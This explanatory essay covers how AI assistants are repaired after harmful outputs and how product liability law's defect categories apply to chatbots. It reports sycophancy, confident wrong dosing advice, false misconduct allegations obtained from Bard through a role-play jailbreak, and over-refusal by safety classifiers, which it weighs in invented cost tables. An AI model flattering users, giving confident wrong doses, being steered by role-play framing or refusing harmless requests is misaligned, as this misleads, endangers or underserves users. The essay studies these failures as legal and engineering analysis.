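# Point Patches and Design Defects in Repairing AI Assistants

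## How an AI assistant's behaviour is made and where it can be repaired

An AI assistant is a software product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The product also includes standing instructions, filters, stored notes about the user and an application with its own features. Assistants sometimes produce harmful outputs, such as false accusations, encouragement of self-harm or wrong medical advice, and the developer then has to decide what to change.

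A *point patch* is a change meant to stop one reported failure, or a narrow set of them, without removing the cause. A *design fix* changes whatever produced the failure, such as the training data, a score used in training, a product feature or the process for approving releases. A point patch can be the sensible response, and a design fix can do damage of its own. Product liability law, which decides when makers must pay for harm their products cause, has long distinguished a flaw in one unit from a flaw in the design that every unit shares, and people now apply that law to chatbots. Using either distinction requires some knowledge of how developers build an assistant.

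### Training the model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large collection of text and has the network repeatedly predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the network outputs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text contains more than ten trillion tokens. The text includes web pages crawled between about March 2013 and May 2026, material from partners, and text that other models generated.

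A repair at this layer means filtering or rebalancing the text and then training again. In principle it can change anything the model does, since every later stage builds on these weights, but it is the slowest kind of repair and an imprecise one. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that nobody can vet such a collection item by item; C4, a popular dataset, included a website that encouraged self-harm. Deleting bad pages is also not enough, because a model can produce harmful text that no single page contained.

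After pre-training, a model continues text plausibly and rarely declines a request. If someone asks it what a certain person was accused of, the most likely continuation is an accusation, true or not. Developers therefore train the model further, in stages collectively called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses, written by people or existing models, and adjust its weights towards those responses. To repair a failure at this stage, the developer writes examples of the answer it wanted and trains the model on them. It is hard to know in advance how far the correction will extend beyond those examples. Henderson and colleagues conjecture that more capable models may generalise better from a few examples of what to decline.

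Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings come from scores called *reward signals*. In the common variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings so that it can score new answers. OpenAI combines many signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts affects the result.

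A developer who repairs something at this stage adds, removes or reweights a signal. The same signals may score answers on many subjects, so the change can improve or worsen answers far removed from the complaint that prompted it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts how preference training lowered the scores of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on some public language tests. Mixing some pre-training back in reduced these drops but did not remove them all.

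Post-training takes far less computation than pre-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total arithmetic) and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pre-training the GPT-3 model underneath. The gap in calendar time is smaller. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with 32 billion weights, gives about 47 days for pre-training and about 9 for post-training. Testing takes additional time. OpenAI shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year, each with new post-training, so a repair of this kind probably takes weeks or months to reach users, but it doesn't have to wait for a new model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers with models in production usually keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models rather than running the pipeline only once.

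### The parts around the model

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages. The model processes it as part of the text it continues, so a new instruction changes behaviour without changing the weights. This is about the fastest repair available. When OpenAI concluded one Sunday in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o was misbehaving, it changed the system prompt that night. The *rollback*, which replaced the update with an earlier version, began the next day and took around 24 hours. A system prompt applies to every conversation in the product that uses it, but not to other companies' products that run on the same model with their own instructions. Its effect also lasts only as long as the instruction stays in place. InstructGPT, for example, produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt included a request for respectful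 language, but Türkoğlu notes that the advantage disappeared without the request.

Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A repair can then be as simple as replacing a document. In one experiment, a system that used a 2016 copy of Wikipedia scored 70% on questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4% on those of 2018, and swapping the copy changed the answers without any retraining. This kind of repair works only when the software finds the right document, and even then models sometimes invent things.

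A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or responses and blocks harmful ones. An AI product can depend heavily on this layer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. According to its system card, the two have the same weights, but Fable, the version for the general public, has extra classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When one of these triggers, the application either blocks the request or passes it to an older model. Developers can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, which makes it an attractive option when time is short. But a classifier can affect every request on a topic, including legitimate ones.

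This side effect, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is called *over-refusal*. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including cases where they were justified. Training can also cause over-refusal. However, safety can improve without increasing over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

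Memory carries information from a user's earlier conversations into the present one, and it can contribute to failures. OpenAI saw cases in which memory worsened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory can also be part of a repair. Danger may show only across several conversations, and OpenAI now has a safeguard that combines safety signals from them. Changes to memory mainly affect users whose history contains something relevant.

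The rest of the application includes everything from age settings to the choice of which model answers. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model. For teenagers, the company built age-specific limits into Astra's post-training, and the application adds break reminders and tools for parents. A product feature can ship like any other software change. It can limit harm whatever the model would have written, but it doesn't change the model's own tendencies, so OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations with the system-level safeguards switched off.

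### One set of weights, many answers

A company runs many copies of each version of a model, but they all have the same weights, so no customer gets a badly assembled one. The same name can refer to different versions over time, so a complaint about an assistant needs to include the date as well as the model's name. OpenAI, for example, cautions that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched under those names.

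A model with the same weights can answer the same question differently each time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free assistants on difficult antibiotic-dosing questions between July and September 2025. Each investigator also gave one assistant the same questions three times, in fresh browser sessions. The recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence, a medical assistant, and by 469% for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's highest answer was on average between five and six times its lowest. These results are for 2025 products, and experts themselves often give ranges for the cases tested. Some of the assistants also draw on outside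 sources, so sampling may not explain all of the variation.

The context a user provides matters at least as much. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, wrote questions from imaginary parents of diabetic children with high blood sugar. They counted the replies that advised giving insulin immediately without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose, an omission that can lead to dangerously low blood sugar. The rate ranged from 34% for one model to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface, though the team tested the chat products on fewer questions, so the comparison is loose. When the parent added a sentence mentioning a recent insulin dose or meal, such replies became very rare in all four models tested this way, but a worried parent may not know to add it.

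The same sensitivity makes repairs hard to judge. A *nearby failure* is a harmful output to a request that differs from the reported one in wording, language, length or setting but not in what matters. The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. Google then removed the summaries for two exact queries, but The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that slightly altered queries such as "lft reference range" still produced them. Storyboard18 describes checks some hours later that found no summaries for the reworded queries either, though Google still offered to take the same questions in its AI Mode. Repairs in training can leave similar gaps. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Peter Henderson, one of the scholars quoted above, was accused of,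 but when the question began with an instruction to be a great private investigator, it produced detailed and false allegations of academic misconduct.

### A dangerous dose

Suppose a man with kidney disease asks an assistant how much of a prescribed drug to take each day. His kidneys clear the drug slowly, so he needs less than the usual amount. He mentions the disease but not how severe it is. The assistant confidently gives a single figure, five times what is safe for him, without asking about his kidney function or suggesting that he call a pharmacist. He takes the dose and ends up in hospital, and the developer receives a complaint with a copy of the conversation.

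The man is invented, but the situation is realistic enough. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports on parents who are suing OpenAI over advice their daughter received on cutting an epilepsy drug before she died. The developer could do any of the following, listed roughly from narrow to broad.

| Repair | Layer | What it could reach |
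|---|---|---|
| Block the question as the man worded it | Application | That wording and little else |
| Train on a corrected answer to his question | Supervised fine-tuning | His question and an unknown number of similar ones |
| Forbid dose figures for this drug | System prompt | Questions about the drug in that product, including harmless ones |
| Supply an up-to-date drug reference | Retrieval | Drugs and conditions that the reference covers |
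| Detect dosing questions and send them to a stronger model or a referral message | Classifier and router | Dosing questions that the classifier recognises, with some over-refusal |
| Require questions about kidneys, weight and other medicines before any dose | System prompt or post-training | Dosing advice in general |
| Score a confident wrong answer below an honest admission of uncertainty | Reward signals | Potentially any subject on which the model's knowledge is thin |

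The layer alone does not determine whether a repair is a point patch or a design fix. Training the model on one corrected answer about a drug changes the weights, but it is a point patch if the model still guesses about every other drug. Adding one line to the system prompt could be a design fix if an old line, such as an instruction to keep answers short and never ask the user questions, caused the problem.

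Some evidence supports the broader repairs. Healey and colleagues conclude that systems for patients should check recent insulin use before they advise on a correction dose, which is the questions-first repair applied to one drug. Hambrick and colleagues found that Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its responses and ChatGPT in none of its 18. A difference that consistent seems more likely to come from how the two companies built their products than from chance in sampling. But Claude's doses agreed with the medical literature 69% of the time, and so did those of Microsoft Copilot, which acknowledged uncertainty once. A model that acknowledges uncertainty may still give the wrong dose, and the man in the example might have taken it anyway.

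The broader repairs also cost more, take longer and change answers that nobody complained about. The developer has to choose a repair based on a record of one conversation. The output might be a rare answer that the model would not repeat in a thousand attempts, or it might be the answer that most people with kidney disease get from the model.

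## The three kinds of product defect and the tests for them

After an accident, makers of physical goods have long faced the similar question of whether one item was made wrong or any item of that model would have done the same. In the United States, the answer affects what an injured person has to prove. The rules are mostly state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of such law called Restatements. A Restatement binds a court only once the court adopts it, but two of them have shaped most of the law on defective products.

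The leading cases involve machines, vehicles and bottles, and lawyers still dispute whether an AI assistant is a product. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that software has features of both a product and a service. When a service causes harm, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care.

### Section 402A

At one time, a person hurt by a product could sue its maker only if the two had a contract. Courts later dropped that requirement, but the injured person still had to prove that the maker had been careless (negligence), and the maker usually held the evidence. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces the move to strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California. In a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle,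 he argued that makers should pay because they are in the best position to anticipate and prevent hazards. The court adopted his view in 1963, and two years later the American Law Institute endorsed strict liability in section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts.

The section applies to businesses that sell a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". If the product reaches the user without substantial change and causes physical harm, the seller is liable even if it took all possible care and never dealt with the user. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, a selection of legal texts, reprints the drafters' explanation that a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Whiskey is defective if it contains a dangerous amount of fusel oil, but not just because it makes people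 drunk.

Anyone can compare the bad whiskey with the good. The drafters probably had such cases in mind, and their definition helped courts much less when every unit was identical and the complaint was about all of them.

### Three categories of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, divides defects into three categories. Under section 2(a), a product has a *manufacturing defect* when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". Under section 2(b), it has a *design defect* when the seller could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under section 2(c), it has a *warning defect* when the seller could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks by providing reasonable instructions or warnings, and the product is not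 reasonably safe without them.

Justice Tobriner of the Supreme Court of California had already given an example of each kind of defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). One soda bottle in ten thousand explodes without explanation. A paydozer, an earth-moving machine, is built as planned but has no rear-view mirrors. A telescope comes with inadequate instructions for fitting its sun filter. An investigator can look for the bottle's defect by comparing it with a sound bottle from the same line, but comparing two paydozers would not reveal the missing mirrors, because neither machine has them.

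The bottler is liable no matter how good its quality control was. But the makers of the paydozer and the telescope can argue about what they could reasonably have done differently, so a strict liability case about a design can resemble a negligence case.

A verdict can be overturned because the jury may have applied the wrong category of defect. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, reprints a 2007 Texas case in which Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a Ford pickup that had gone about 4,100 miles, and its rear axle assembly came apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford said the crash had torn the axle loose. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the truck's condition was unreasonably dangerous, but not that a manufacturing defect must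 be a departure from Ford's specifications or planned output. The jurors might therefore have based their verdict on a design defect, which in Texas would have required them to find that a safer alternative existed, and the judge had not asked them about that.

### When nobody can identify the defect

Sometimes an accident suggests a defect, but nobody knows exactly what failed. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) covers these *malfunctions*. A court may infer that the product was defective when sold if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. Evidence can include similar accidents, expert testimony on possible causes, and how soon after purchase the product failed.

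Judge Porter of a federal appeals court explained the limits of this rule in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026). Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off while she was driving in 2016, and that she then hit a hillside. The court refused to let her rely on section 3 because the airbag system still existed. Her own expert had recommended taking its control module apart, but nobody had done so. The court found her evidence too weak in any case, because the car was 14 years old and had been through three owners, several repairs and more than 93,000 miles. Porter contrasted her case with one in which a jury could consider an unidentified defect in a coffee maker that its owner had used once.

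Courts disagree about the rule in section 3. Some have applied it to products that were still available for inspection, though Porter thought few of them had examined the point closely. New York courts require the injured person to prove that the product did not perform as intended and to exclude all causes for which the defendants are not responsible. In Texas, Justice Hecht wrote in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* (2004) that section 3 does not accurately restate the state's law.

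### The consumer expectations test

Courts mostly use one of two tests to decide whether a design is defective, and *Barker* sets out both. In 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine that raises loads on forks, on sharply sloping ground at a building site in Santa Cruz. The regular driver had called in sick because he thought the loader unsuitable for that day's lifts. When a load of lumber seemed to be tipping, other workers shouted to Barker to jump, and a piece of lumber struck him as he scrambled away. He argued that the loader needed stabilising arms, a roll bar, seat belts and safer controls. The judge told the jury that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the maker. The Supreme Court of California reversed, and Tobriner's opinion allowed Barker to win under either test.

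Under the *consumer expectations test*, jurors work through these steps:

1. They decide whether the person was using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. An inexperienced driver lifting lumber on a slope could count as foreseeable, even if the maker had not intended it.
2. They decide whether the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect.
3. They decide whether the defect was there when the product left the maker, and whether it was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

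If the answer is yes each time, the maker is liable. It can't defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise.

Tobriner treated consumers' expectations as a minimum standard, whereas Section 402A had in effect made them a maximum, since a buyer who knew of a danger could not complain of it. He cited an earlier case where the court held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective, although anyone could see the hole. In his view, a maker should not escape liability just because the public has a low opinion of its product.

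Sixteen years later, in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), Justice Baxter explained when the consumer expectations test applies. Terri Soule's Camaro had collided with a skidding car. Its left front wheel broke loose and, she said, crushed the floor into her feet, fracturing both ankles. She blamed a bad weld, which would be a manufacturing defect, and the placement of the bracket that attached the wheel, which would be a design defect. The jury awarded her $1.65 million. The Supreme Court of California let the award stand, but held that the trial judge should not have given the jury the consumer expectations test, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel bracket should behave in a collision at a disputed angle and speed. The test applies when ordinary drivers do know what to expect, such as that a car won't explode while idling at a stoplight, or roll over and catch fire at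 two miles an hour.

General Motors wanted the court to exclude complex products from the test. Baxter declined, because even a complex product can fail in a way that ordinary people can judge. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), the California Court of Appeal held that a trial judge was wrong to rule out the test as a matter of law in a suit over a Honda Civic.

The man with kidney disease in the earlier example could use this test. Nobody who mentions kidney disease to an assistant expects it to recommend five times the safe dose with complete confidence. He would not have to show that a better assistant was feasible. The developer would reply that people have no settled idea of how accurately a chatbot should calculate doses, and that they know chatbots make mistakes. The man seems to have the stronger argument when the error is this large. If the dose had been a fifth too high,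 a court would be more likely to want expert testimony and a comparison of designs.

### The risk-utility test

Tobriner's other test, which he called risk-benefit, is now better known as the *risk-utility test*. The injured person shows that the design caused the injury. In California, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

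Those drawbacks can include new dangers. Lull's experts said that seat belts would make it harder for a driver to leave the loader quickly in an emergency. Tobriner also discussed a case about a car whose fuel tank exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but made other, more common accidents worse.

A California maker can lose under this test even if it designed the product carefully, because the jury judges the product with hindsight. The Restatement (Third) is closer to negligence. It covers only foreseeable risks, and Clune notes that its drafters openly acknowledged their debt to a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 negligence case. In that formula, someone should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

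B < P × L

According to Clune, courts have also differed over what to compare. Some weighed the costs and benefits of the whole product, and others only those of the missing safety feature. An AI assistant that answers millions of useful questions would nearly always pass the whole-product test. A jury looking only at the missing feature would consider whether one change, such as having the assistant ask about kidney function, was worth making. That test is much harder for the developer to pass and more useful for choosing a repair.

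### Who has to prove that a safer design existed

A *reasonable alternative design* is a safer design that the maker could have used at acceptable cost. A competitor's product can be evidence of one. Soule's experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far back a loose wheel could travel. General Motors answered that the Mustang's arrangement didn't suit the Camaro and wasn't clearly safer in every kind of collision. In a case about medical advice, a lawyer suing over ChatGPT might point to Claude, which acknowledged uncertainty far more often in the tests by Hambrick and colleagues. That would help show that such a design is feasible, but not that it prevents injuries.

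Under the Restatement (Third), the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative existed. This usually applies even to someone who argues that the product is too dangerous to sell at all. California instead puts the burden on the maker, which knows more about its own design decisions. General Motors complained that this forced it to prove a negative. Baxter replied that a maker doesn't have to show that its design was the safest possible, only that its benefits outweighed its dangers.

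States have gone different ways, and some use elements of both tests. The table gives the main groups in Clune's survey.

| Rule for design defects | Where | Must the injured person prove a safer design? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont | No, but they may use one as evidence |
| Consumer expectations, plus an alternative design | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia | Yes |
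| Risk-utility | 15 states, including Texas, Georgia, Michigan and Ohio, and Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| Either test, as the injured person chooses | Alaska, Hawaii, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington | Not if they rely on consumer expectations |
| Risk-utility if the facts are too complex for ordinary experience, otherwise either test | California, Arizona, Colorado, Florida | Not in California, where the maker bears the burden |

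A few of these entries are open to question. Clune puts Minnesota in the risk-utility group, but Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, reported that an injured person there did not have to prove a feasible alternative as part of the initial case. Clune lists Florida based on a 2020 decision by an intermediate court, which she describes as overruling the state's supreme court. An intermediate court cannot do that, so Florida's place in the table is doubtful. Pennsylvania courts have declined to adopt the Restatement (Third), although the state's highest court drew on some of its principles.

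The differences may matter less in practice than they appear to in the table. Clune cites a survey of states that use the pure consumer expectations test, where injured people almost always introduced evidence of an alternative design anyway. Someone suing over a chatbot's answer would probably do the same in any state, because jurors will likely want to know what the developer should have built instead.

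### The medicine dose, with numbers

Suppose that the developer could have built an assistant that asks about kidney function, weight and other medicines before it gives a dose. If the answers are missing or worrying, it gives no figure and refers the user to a pharmacist. *All the figures in this example are invented.*

The existing assistant receives 10 million dosing questions a year, and 20 of them lead to a serious injury. Each injury costs $500,000 on average, counting medical care, lost earnings and suffering, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The safer design would prevent 60% of that harm, or $6 million a year, and would cost $1.5 million a year to build and run.

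The safer design would also cause some over-refusal. Nearly all the questions are harmless, so each percentage point of over-refusal means about 100,000 harmless questions refused. Suppose a refusal costs the user $10 on average, mostly in time spent calling a pharmacist.

| Yearly figures, all invented | 2% over-refusal | 6% over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $6 million | $6 million |
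| Engineering and running cost | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Harmless questions refused | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Cost of those refusals | $2 million | $6 million |
| Total cost of the safer design | $3.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Harm avoided minus total cost | $2.5 million | −$1.5 million |

With 2% over-refusal, the safer design is worth having, and the existing assistant fails the risk-utility test. With 6%, the same safety benefit no longer justifies the cost, and the existing assistant passes. In general, the existing design fails when

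H > E + (N × r × c)

where H is the harm avoided, E the engineering and running cost, N the number of harmless questions, r the share refused and c the cost of one refusal. With these numbers, the result changes at an over-refusal rate of 4.5%.

The cost of a refusal is probably the hardest to estimate. If it were $25 instead of $10, the result would change at 1.8% over-refusal, so the safer design would fail even at 2%. Some people who get no answer will guess a dose or skip their medicine, and the cost of any resulting injuries must be subtracted from the $6 million. A jury would normally hear experts argue about these quantities and then form a judgement, rather than complete a table like this.

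A high over-refusal rate rules out only the alternative design that has it, and the man's lawyers need only one good alternative. They could propose a narrower design that asks the same questions but withholds a figure only when the user reports kidney disease and can't say how severe it is. Suppose this design prevents 40% of the harm, or $4 million, costs as much to build and run as the broader one, and refuses 0.5% of harmless questions, which adds $500,000 to its cost. Its benefits would then exceed its costs by $2 million.

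The alternative design must also be one that would have helped this man. In *Soule*, the court held that a defect is not a legal cause of an injury that would have happened without the defect. If the man would have ignored the referral and taken the same dose, he loses even though the safer design would have protected other people.

### What each category implies for repair

A court that finds a defect normally orders the maker to pay money and leaves the repair up to them. The kind of defect still indicates which repair would prevent the next injury. A bottler that finds one cracked bottle can destroy it, check the rest of the batch, and keep making bottles to the same plan. The maker of the paydozer would achieve little by fitting mirrors only to the machine that had hit someone. The telescope's maker could rewrite the instructions without changing the telescope.

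For an assistant, replacing a bad unit might mean shutting down a server that was running the wrong version of the model. Blocking the exact question the man typed also treats his answer as an isolated fault. If other people with kidney disease get similar answers, the fault is in the design, and the developer has to change whatever produces them, for instance by making the assistant ask about kidney function first.

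Warning users that the assistant may misjudge doses for people with kidney disease would be much cheaper than changing the design, and the assistant would not have to refuse anyone. But the warning would help only if the man read it and believed it over the dose stated confidently on the same screen. The developer could add the warning at once and change the design later. Both may be needed, because one accident can involve more than one kind of defect. Barker complained of missing warnings as well as a bad design, and Soule complained of a bad weld as well as a badly placed bracket.

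## Whether a single harmful output is a malfunction or a design defect

An engineer can compare a car with its maker's drawings to tell a manufacturing defect, such as a bad weld, from a design defect, such as a badly placed bracket. Lawyers disagree about what to compare an assistant's harmful answer with. The injured person usually has much less to prove if the answer counts as a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect.

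Courts have settled very little of this. In 2024, the American Law Institute began a project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to give courts principles for physical harm caused by AI. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, one of the two scholars who write its drafts, said at the start that there were not yet enough decided cases to restate.

### Every copy is the same

The simplest answer is that a harmful output comes from the design, because every copy of a model has the same weights. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, the project's other reporter, considers chatbots that encourage suicide or agree with a psychotic user's delusions. He thinks these behaviors are probably not manufacturing defects, because they affect the whole product line, and manufacturing defects are generally flaws in how a particular item was built.

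Work on other kinds of harm also focuses on the system's design. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats invented legal citations as a calculable consequence of the model's architecture and the input, and therefore as a foreseeable engineering risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) would hold a model's creator liable for a false accusation if it resulted from a defective design, meaning that a better design was available at the time.

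Sampling slightly complicates the distinction between a malfunction and a design defect. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous dose once in every thousand identical requests. That answer differs from a bad unit such as an exploding soda bottle, which has a crack that the other bottles lack. The copy of the model that gave the dangerous answer is indistinguishable from the rest and would answer the same question safely 999 times out of a thousand. The answer resulted from the developer's choice to sample and from the model's weights, which set its probability.

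A flaw can appear in every copy of a model without anyone having designed it. Ramakrishnan describes pre-training as an automated trial-and-error search that discovers the weights. A developer may write a faultless system prompt but test too little, and release a model with a harmful tendency that nobody noticed. He thinks asking jurors about an "alternative design" would confuse them in that case, since the real complaint is about the testing. He would rather have them decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

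### When a defect in the group counts against each member

A European ruling addresses how far a problem in a product line counts against a single item. Boston Scientific sold pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in Germany. The pacemakers belonged to a series whose batteries might run down early, so surgeons replaced them. Hospitals destroyed the old devices without testing them, so nobody could say whether they had been faulty. The health insurers wanted the company to pay for the operations.

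West (2015), in *Defective Products*, describes the two questions before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The first was whether a device could count as defective without proof that it had the fault, and the second was whether the cost of surgery to replace it was damage for personal injury. In March 2015 the Court answered yes to the first, ruling that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective. Judge Porter was much stricter about the uninspected airbags in *Coates*.

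The ruling has limits. Courthouse News reports that the Court relied on the vulnerability of people with pacemakers, who are entitled to expect more safety than users of other medical products. People who ask an assistant for recipes are not vulnerable in that way, although patients who ask one for doses come closer. *What constitutes defective product*, a note by the law firm Michelmores, adds that a claimant must still prove that the defect caused the damage.

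It is easier to attribute a group's defect to a single copy of an assistant than it was to a single pacemaker, because copies of the same weights are identical, while pacemakers from one series may differ. If testers show that a version tends to recommend dangerous doses to people with kidney disease, then the copy that answered the man in the earlier example had that tendency too. But a claimant must still have suffered damage, as the pacemaker patients did by undergoing surgery. A user who never received a dangerous answer has nothing to claim for.

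In a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the maker must pay for replacement surgery when it is necessary to restore the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. The defibrillators had a different fault, a magnetic switch that could stick, and the maker had advised doctors to turn that function off. The Court left the German judges to decide whether turning it off would have been enough. A court could ask much the same question about a developer that disables one feature of an assistant instead of retraining the model.

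### Every answer as a separate unit

The opposing argument is that the developer's product is each answer, not the model. An assistant produces each answer afresh, much as a factory fills each bottle. The developer's policies forbid dangerous medical advice, so a dangerous answer departs from the intended design, and such a departure brings strict liability. This strongly favors injured people, who would need little evidence beyond the conversation and the published policy.

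Lawyers have begun to plead manufacturing defects as well as design defects against AI companies. Mondaq's *How will courts address potential liability against AI companies* describes one example, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a suit over sexually explicit images that the chatbot Grok made of a woman. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports the same two claims in a proposed class action.

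The figures in the class action fit the design defect claim better. According to the complaint, which the ABA Journal cites, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and between 41% and 65% contained sexualised content. Not all of those images were necessarily unlawful. But if the proportion is roughly right, they made up about half of the output, and it is hard to see them as isolated malfunctions.

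Geistfeld argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, which the American Law Institute posted in July 2026, that treating harmful outputs as departures would also discourage safety work. His argument starts with an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag follows those triggers exactly and a passenger is hurt anyway, it has done what its maker intended and has not malfunctioned.

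According to Geistfeld, AI developers typically express safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the developer's evident intention is the safe outcome itself. Every injury that the measure was supposed to prevent departs from that intention and so meets the Restatement (Third)'s definition of a malfunction. The developer would be strictly liable however well it built the measure, even if nobody could have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls this a *perfection tax* because it penalises a developer for adding a measure that reduces harm without eliminating it.

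Some invented figures show how the tax could work. An assistant without a self-harm filter contributes to 100 serious injuries a year, each worth $500,000 in damages. The injured people have to prove a design defect, and only five of them manage it, so the developer pays $2.5 million. It then adds a filter that prevents 90 of the injuries. The ten that remain are all failures of the filter, and all ten people win. The developer now pays $5 million, plus the cost of the filter. In general, adding the filter increases what the developer pays in damages when

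1 − f > p

where f is the share of injuries that the filter prevents and p is the share of injured people who would have won without it.

The example depends on p being low. If filters are cheap and competitors already use them, a developer without one is easy to sue successfully, because the filter is a reasonable alternative design. If 30 of the 100 people could win, the developer would pay $15 million without the filter and $5 million with it. The perfection tax is therefore most serious where design defects are hardest to prove.

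A developer could also dispute the premise. Engineers commonly set a safety classifier to block anything that scores above a threshold, after measuring how many harmful requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A classifier that misses only as often as they planned for arguably meets its specification, so it would have no manufacturing defect under the Texas rule in the Ledesma case. The dispute would then be over whether the threshold was reasonable, which is a design question. Still, jurors may find a published promise to filter harmful content easier to apply than a threshold. If courts treated such promises as specifications, developers would have a reason to promise less.

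### What an informed user expects

Geistfeld's remedy relies on a different reading of section 402A. Most lawyers assume that its drafters wrote it for manufacturing defects, and the Restatement (Third) followed that assumption. Because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, it defined both as departures from the intended design. The consumer expectations test therefore had little use.

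Building on work by Michael Green, Geistfeld argues that section 402A rested on a warranty in tort law, an assurance that a product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Unlike a contract warranty, it did not require the injured person to have dealt with the seller or to give notice of the problem, and the seller could not disclaim it. On this reading, a court considers whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People who have received an adequate warning of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to eliminate all risk, so an injury alone does not show a malfunction, and the perfection tax disappears.

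Historians give other accounts. Pushaw's *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* recounts how George Priest traced the rapid spread of strict liability to enterprise liability, the theory that businesses should bear the cost of the accidents their products cause. If that was the purpose, holding developers liable for failures they could not avoid looks less like a mistake. But a court could adopt Geistfeld's standard for its practical effects without accepting his history.

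The standard is hard to apply because a user's expectation could concern either how often the assistant fails or what kind of answer it gives. In the invented figures for the dosing assistant, one question in 500,000 led to a serious injury. A user who knew this would hardly expect perfection, so the man with kidney disease loses if the expectation concerns frequency, but he could win if it concerns the kind of answer, however rare such answers were. The second reading seems closer to how people think about safety, but it brings back some of the perfection tax, because a developer can't guarantee that a given kind of answer will never occur.

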